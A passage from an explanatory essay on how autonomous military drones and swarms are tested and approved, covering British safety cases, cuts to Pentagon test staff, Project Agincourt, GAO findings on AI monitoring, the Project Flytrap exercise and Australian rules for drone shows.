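Britain's Ministry of Defence relies heavily on cases like this. Its Defence Standard 00-56 requires contractors to make a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A case for search flights over farmland would therefore not cover flying the same drones near a town. The ministry's 2024 AI rules, JSP 936, also make senior officers responsible for the ethical and safe use of AI in each part of the organisation.

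An assurance case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. He also found that the company hired as an independent adviser had failed to challenge the work properly. A separate reviewer helps only if they have the time, the expertise and a reason to look for mistakes.

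### Fewer testers, faster approval

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. His memo cited an internal review that found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The department also expected to save money. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, replied that the smaller office might not be able to oversee critical programmes adequately.

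Some of the cut work may well have been redundant, but the office's legal duties stayed the same, and the systems it judges are getting harder to test. Someone still has to notice, for example, when a swarm's test plan leaves out bursts of lost messages.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, had recommended changes two months earlier that do not fit neatly on either side. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) found that AI and autonomous systems are hard to assure because their choices are difficult to explain and depend heavily on their training data. It recommended that:

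- contracts require developers to disclose which parts of a system use AI, so that testers do not miss any
- programmes bring in testers and operators early, when mistakes are cheapest to fix
- the department provide shared, validated simulation tools, so that each programme does not have to build its own
- test safety rules take account of the lower risk to life when a vehicle has no crew

Most of these would make testing faster and better. The last one needs some care with swarms, since people on the ground can still be hurt.

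The Pentagon's leaders want to go further and judge systems by how they perform in use. In September 2026, Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, which is to create an Autonomous Warfare Command for drones and robots. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in October that the military would decide which systems to expand and which to cut based on competitions, exercises and combat performance, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Hegseth argues that war is changing faster than the process that supports it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

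There is a good case for this approach. If opponents change their jamming every few months and a company waits more than a year for a test range, the results may be out of date before anyone reads them. Troops in the field also meet conditions that no test designer would have listed. Delay leaves soldiers to manage with older equipment.

Hegseth applied similar reasoning to defences against drones in a memo he signed on 28 September. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Approvers must accept relevant test results from other parts of the government, and they can grant temporary approval when tests point to a low or manageable risk. These details may have changed, because he issued a corrected copy of recent counter-drone guidance in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth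 issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). If the department extended the rule on shared results to swarms, the usefulness of those results would depend largely on whether the earlier tests used the same kind of jamming.

Learning from use also requires someone to record what goes wrong. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon division that helps staff follow its AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but early fielding depends more on monitoring than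 on any other part of the process.

An opponent that discovers a way to make the drones collide may also save it for an important battle, so months of successful use would not reveal the weakness. Early fielding is therefore much better at finding common faults than the ones an opponent would most like to exploit.

It is not yet clear how independent the new organisation's testers will be. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies the unit leading the project as the one to watch for developmental testing, and a separate task force as the one to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate proposal for a similar command would give it authority over operational tests. A command that buys, promotes and judges drones would learn quickly from its users, but it would also have a reason to accept a weak result. *Internal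 Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating.

### The standards at Project Flytrap

In May 2026, nearly 1,000 people took part in Project Flytrap, a multinational exercise in Lithuania with drone swarms, jammers and defences against drones. Military Times reported that the US Army used test standards from Joint Interagency Task Force 401 for the first time and collected data on more than 20 systems.

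The public accounts do not explain what the standards measure or what counts as a pass. The task force's main job is countering drones, so the standards were probably written for defensive systems. The systems on trial included drones that the Army had not yet fielded, so the standards could cover drones too. But there is no public evidence that they set requirements for a swarm controller.

Testing a defense against drones requires different measurements from testing a swarm's controller. A defensive system might pass by stopping nine out of ten attacking drones, but that score would not show whether the attackers kept a safe distance from one another, stayed inside their boundary or responded properly to lost messages. The troops sometimes used tens of drones at once, but a large group is not necessarily a swarm in the sense used here, since each drone may have its own pilot.

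The exercise could still produce useful evidence about swarms if the Army also recorded the attackers' positions and messages. A defender who jams the attackers and changes methods when the attackers adapt resembles the adaptive adversary in Directive 3000.09.

### Permission for a drone show

Civil regulators, by contrast, first ask whether a flight endangers people who have nothing to do with it. Australia's standard drone rules allow a pilot to fly only one drone at a time, in daylight, and at least 30 metres from anyone not involved. A night show with 500 drones breaks the first two rules, so its operator needs a certificate from the Civil Aviation Safety Authority and specific permission to fly at night and to fly more than one drone per pilot.

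The operator has to explain how it will manage the risks, but the regulator does not normally send someone to approve each launch, so the pilot decides. At Docklands, the pilot did not know that the company's written plan allowed for a test drone. A regulator might discover such a gap by watching a rehearsal or questioning the crew, but not by reading the plan alone.
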